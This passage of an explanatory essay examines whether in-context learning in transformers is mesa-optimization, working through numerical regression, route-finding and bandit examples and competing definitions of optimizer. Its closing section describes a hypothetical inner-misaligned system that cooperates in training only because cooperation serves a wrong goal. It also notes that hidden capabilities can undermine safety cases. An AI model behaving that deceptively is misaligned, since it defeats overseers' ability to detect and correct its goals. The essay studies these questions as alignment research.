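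Finally, the patterns themselves change over time. Sometimes rain and sun alternate, sometimes long spells become more likely to end, and sometimes a cycle such as rain, rain, sun repeats. A predictor could store every pattern, but there are 256 possible patterns if the last three days determine the next, and more than four billion if the last five do. A procedure that counts what followed similar stretches of weather needs no such list. Demski thought that it might at some point become easier for a system to learn this general procedure than the specific patterns, and that this might count as mesa-optimization. The later experiments on task diversity found a similar change in small transformers.

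Demski wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for a system with a general-purpose learning algorithm, not one that had "merely" learned a very good conditional model of its data. He wasn't sure which description fitted GPT-3. When it wrote literary parodies of Harry Potter, it drew on a great deal of prior knowledge and could not have learned to do the same in an alien language, but it did perform a new task after a minimal demonstration.

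Demski cared about the distinction because the training data should limit the behavior of a system that only locates tasks, while a system that learns on the fly has more room to pursue the wrong goal competently. However, a general learner is not necessarily an optimizer under the 2019 definition. The counting procedure, for example, can adapt to any of the billions of weather patterns without comparing or scoring candidate patterns. Demski also separated mesa-searchers, which do compare candidates, from mesa-controllers, which move toward a goal by simple rules, as a thermostat does.

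### The argument against mesa-optimization

These doubts suggest a general argument:

1. A mesa-optimizer searches through candidates for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents.
2. Inferring a latent task or retrieving a stored skill requires no such search.
3. In-context learning is inference or retrieval.
4. Therefore, in-context learning is not mesa-optimization.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a system may search even when it doesn't need to. Gradient descent on the ridge loss, for example, searches for a number that a single division would give. For the argument to work, the second premise would have to be that inference and retrieval never involve search.

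A network that retrieves a task can still be an optimizer, even if it chooses from a short list. If the stored tasks are w = 1 and w = −1 and the demonstrations are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the tasks' total squared errors are 5 and 45. A network that computed both errors and chose the task with the lower one would be comparing candidates by a score, so it would fit the 2019 definition more literally than an attention layer that takes a single gradient step.

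A network could also retrieve the right task without comparing anything. In this example, it could choose w = 1 whenever the first input and output have the same sign. The two networks would usually agree, so their answers would rarely show which method they used. The task vectors of Gibson and colleagues, which seemed to encode a posterior over stored chains, don't show this either, because a network could obtain such a posterior by scoring every chain or by using a learned shortcut from the sequence to the probabilities.

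A model can also search after retrieving a task. Suppose each demonstration gives two towns and the shortest route between them. The model might recognize the task immediately and then apply a stored route-finding skill, which compares routes of 9, 12 and 15 kilometers and returns the 9-kilometer one. The model would then be running a mesa-optimizer, but its objective would be the length of the route, not the error on the demonstrations. In-context learning would have selected this optimizer but would not itself be an optimizer. This case may matter more for safety than a fitted line, because a stored skill could have a much richer objective.

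### Two meanings of inference

Whether in-context learning is inference or retrieval depends on how broadly we use those terms. Used narrowly, they mean that the model chooses from a fixed list of tasks it learned in pretraining. This describes the regression networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on few rules, and plausibly GPT-3 translating French. It doesn't describe networks that handle new linear rules as well as old ones. It is also hard to reconcile with LLaMA-2 learning to tell two people's private messages apart, unless the list contains general features such as punctuation habits.

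In the broad sense, a system does inference if its predictions roughly match those of some Bayesian predictor. The networks that matched ridge regression on new rules meet this definition, whether or not they computed their predictions by gradient descent.

The argument is persuasive only if the meaning of "inference" changes partway through. If the word is used narrowly, it is easier to believe that no search takes place, but the argument then doesn't cover all in-context learning. If it is used broadly, the argument covers nearly all in-context learning but gives no reason to exclude search.

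Researchers could still rule out mesa-optimization for a particular model on a particular task by showing that the model goes directly from features of the prompt to a stored skill, and that the skill itself involves no search. They would need evidence about the model's internal steps, and the result would not automatically extend to other tasks.

### Three ways in which both can be true

Inference can describe what a network computes while optimization describes how it does so. In that case, the Bayesian account also helps explain the mesa-objective. In the regression example, the ridge penalty reflects how widely the rules varied in training. With a penalty of 5, the network would give w = 1 after the two demonstrations, even though w = 2 fits both perfectly.

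A network that had learned this objective would keep underestimating w on short prompts if users gave it rules with larger w than those in its training data. This is a mild version of the problem with the maze agent that heads for red objects. The network optimizes competently, but its objective suited the training data rather than the new situation. Describing the network as Bayesian would still be correct, and would predict the error.

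A model may retrieve common tasks and fit rare ones. The synthetic-task transformers switched between these behaviors depending on the number of training tasks, the size of the network and the length of training. A test that used only familiar tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words, could therefore miss an optimizer that the same language model used for unfamiliar rules. Because of transient generalization, a network might also have lost its fitting procedure by the end of training.

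The change also need not be all-or-nothing. If the memorizing and generalizing predictors have equal weights in Wurgaft and colleagues' average, the question of which one the network "really" uses may have no answer. (The generalizing predictor need not be an optimizer, since for the urns it only counts balls.)

Different components of a network could perform retrieval and optimization, with retrieval providing a starting point that optimization improves. Suppose a network's early layers recognize a familiar type of task and set w to 1 in the model y = wx. On the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), the remaining errors are 1 and 2, and a gradient step of size 0.1 moves w to 1.5. A second step moves it to 1.75, whereas two steps from 0 reach only 1.5.

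The one-step construction of von Oswald and colleagues is compatible with a network that combines retrieval and optimization, because its gradient step starts from an initial estimate. The construction uses the same estimate for every sequence, but a combined network would have to choose it based on the prompt. Researchers could test for this by disabling the components that seem to recognize the task. If the later layers still reduced the error from a worse starting point, the two processes would be separable. The attention-head experiments on recognition and learning separated components in a similar way, but they measured effects on label scores, not the improvement of an estimate.

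### Optimal behavior without optimization

Bayesian behavior is not evidence of optimization just because the two can coexist. A gambler can choose between two slot machines. One pays out with probability 0.6, and the other has an unknown payout probability, with every value equally likely. The table shows the expected number of wins if the gambler chooses optimally after the first play.

| Plays left | Known machine first | Unknown machine first |
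|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.43 |

With four plays left, the gambler should start with the unknown machine. It has a lower chance of paying out on that play, but a win would be a reason to keep playing it. Calculating the table requires looking ahead through the possible results and the best response to each. An agent that tries the unknown machine at exactly the right time might therefore seem to be planning.

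But the rule "try the unknown machine first if at least four plays remain" gives the same first choice without lookahead. Reinforcement learning could produce this rule, a calculation over future plays, or something in between. All of them would earn the same reward, so neither the reward nor the choice would show which one the agent had learned.

Behavior can be more informative in harder tasks. No short rule gives the best move in every chess or Go position, so programs usually look ahead. One participant in the 2020 debate found it hard to imagine how an agent could quickly find the exits of new mazes without something like search. Strong performance on many unfamiliar mazes or positions is better evidence of search than good choices between two slot machines, though it is still indirect. Most few-shot prompts are more like the slot-machine task, since a model may be able to answer them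 by counting, comparing them with similar examples or recalling a stored association.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

Von Oswald and colleagues took the word "mesa-optimizer" from Hubinger and colleagues but used it more loosely. They chose it to emphasize that the network acquires the mechanism through training. Their hypothesis requires gradient steps on an in-context loss, but the network need not represent that loss explicitly or compare several candidates.

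In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Hubinger called his definition of an optimizer "very mechanistic". He contrasted it with others, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals if that helps to predict its behavior. Good few-shot performance might be enough to call a model an optimizer by Dennett's standard, but under a mechanistic definition researchers have to find a search process inside the model.

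The second construction of von Oswald and colleagues shows how difficult this can be. In the ridge-regression example, the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a penalty of 1 give w = 10/6 and a prediction of 5 for an input of 3. Gradient descent on w produces the predictions 3, 4.2 and 4.68 as it approaches 5. The construction's layers instead gradually divide the new input by 6, turning 3 into 0.5. A single gradient step then multiplies 0.5 by 10, the sum of each input times its output.

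If each layer removed 60 percent of the remaining error, the rescaled input would go from 0.3 to 0.42 to 0.468. Stopping after one, two or three layers would give the predictions 3, 4.2 and 4.68, the same as gradient descent on w. But no layer improves an estimate of w, and the outputs of the demonstrations are not used until the last step. One could call this a search for the right rescaling, but it minimizes a quantity other than the error on the demonstrations.

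People also disagree about what it means to represent an objective. After von Oswald and colleagues published their first regression results, a critic objected online that the networks contained a formula that happened to be the gradient of the squared error, but no general procedure for taking gradients. With w = 0 and the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), gradient descent on the squared error changes w in proportion to 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. On the absolute error, the size of each miss doesn't matter, so the change is proportional to 1 + 2 = 3. If the second output were 40 instead of 4, the first sum would rise to 82 and the second would stay at 3. A layer trained on squared error cannot switch to the other rule when a user would prefer to ignore such outliers.

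The critic therefore wanted to reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that can pursue a different objective when given one. Some alignment researchers call this ability retargetable search. A defender of the results found the requirement sensible but hard to apply. He asked whether a network would qualify if a prompt could switch it between three kinds of error, or if someone could change its objective by editing one internal number. The table compares the three standards.

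| Process | Fits the account of von Oswald and colleagues | Fits the definition of Hubinger and colleagues | Retargetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step in one attention layer | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Several gradient steps that refine w | Yes | Probably | No, if the weights fix the loss |
| Comparing the errors of all stored tasks | No, because it uses no gradient | Yes | Only if it can use another score |
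| Going directly from features of the prompt to a task | No | No | No |
| A stored skill that compares routes | No, because it fits no model | Yes | Only if it can use another criterion |

The looser usage therefore excludes some searches that the 2019 definition covers, because they use no gradient, yet it includes a single gradient step, which may not count as a search. A much broader definition would make the question uninteresting. In the 2020 debate, Shah said that if search covers everything people loosely call search, any generally intelligent policy is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so we learn nothing new by discovering one.

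*MesaNet* raises the different question of whether the prefix "mesa" applies. Its layers clearly optimize, but training did not have to find the procedure. Training does determine the data that each layer fits, because the learned keys and values serve as its inputs and targets. A programmer can therefore know that the layer minimizes a squared error without knowing what the targets represent.

### What alignment researchers concluded from the experiments

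In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They thought that producing it in an existing system would probably require a set-up designed for the purpose. The first regression experiments come close to this, since their set-up forced the networks to learn in context. Finding an optimizer in those networks would therefore be consistent with what Hubinger and colleagues expected, but it would not show that pretraining on text produces one.

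Some researchers drew a stronger conclusion from the first regression results. The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* quotes David Dalrymple's view that they are "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". In *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a reviewer named Blaine recalled being excited at first because people concerned about mesa-optimizers finally had something to examine, but reached a skeptical conclusion.

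Other participants in the discussion of the regression results argued that a network's objective matters more than whether it is called a mesa-optimizer. They said that reducing the error on ten demonstrations gives a network no reason to seek power or to consider the effects of its outputs on the world. One participant who did call these networks mesa-optimizers agreed that they only improve the fit of an internal model to the data. He thought the results still mattered because they were evidence against a common claim that training would be unlikely to find an internal optimization algorithm. The results were not evidence against the separate claim that training favors harmless objectives of this kind over objectives about the world.

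Ruling out search would not remove the concern either. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argued that a system can plan without searching. It could keep its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two by direct calculation, much as calculus can find the top of a curve without trying points along it. Such a system could improve its training score by learning more about the world while its goal remained wrong. It might then cooperate in training only because cooperation served that goal.

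Even if a model can only retrieve tasks it already knows, that limit may also be less reassuring than it seems. In the 2020 debate, one participant observed that the ability to learn new tasks from a prompt could undermine a safety case that depends on a system lacking some capability. But he added that restricting a system to known tasks might not help much, because developers could misjudge how far those tasks extend. In a small example from the GPT-J experiment, combined function vectors worked better on one task than ten demonstrations did, so the model could do more than its few-shot performance showed.
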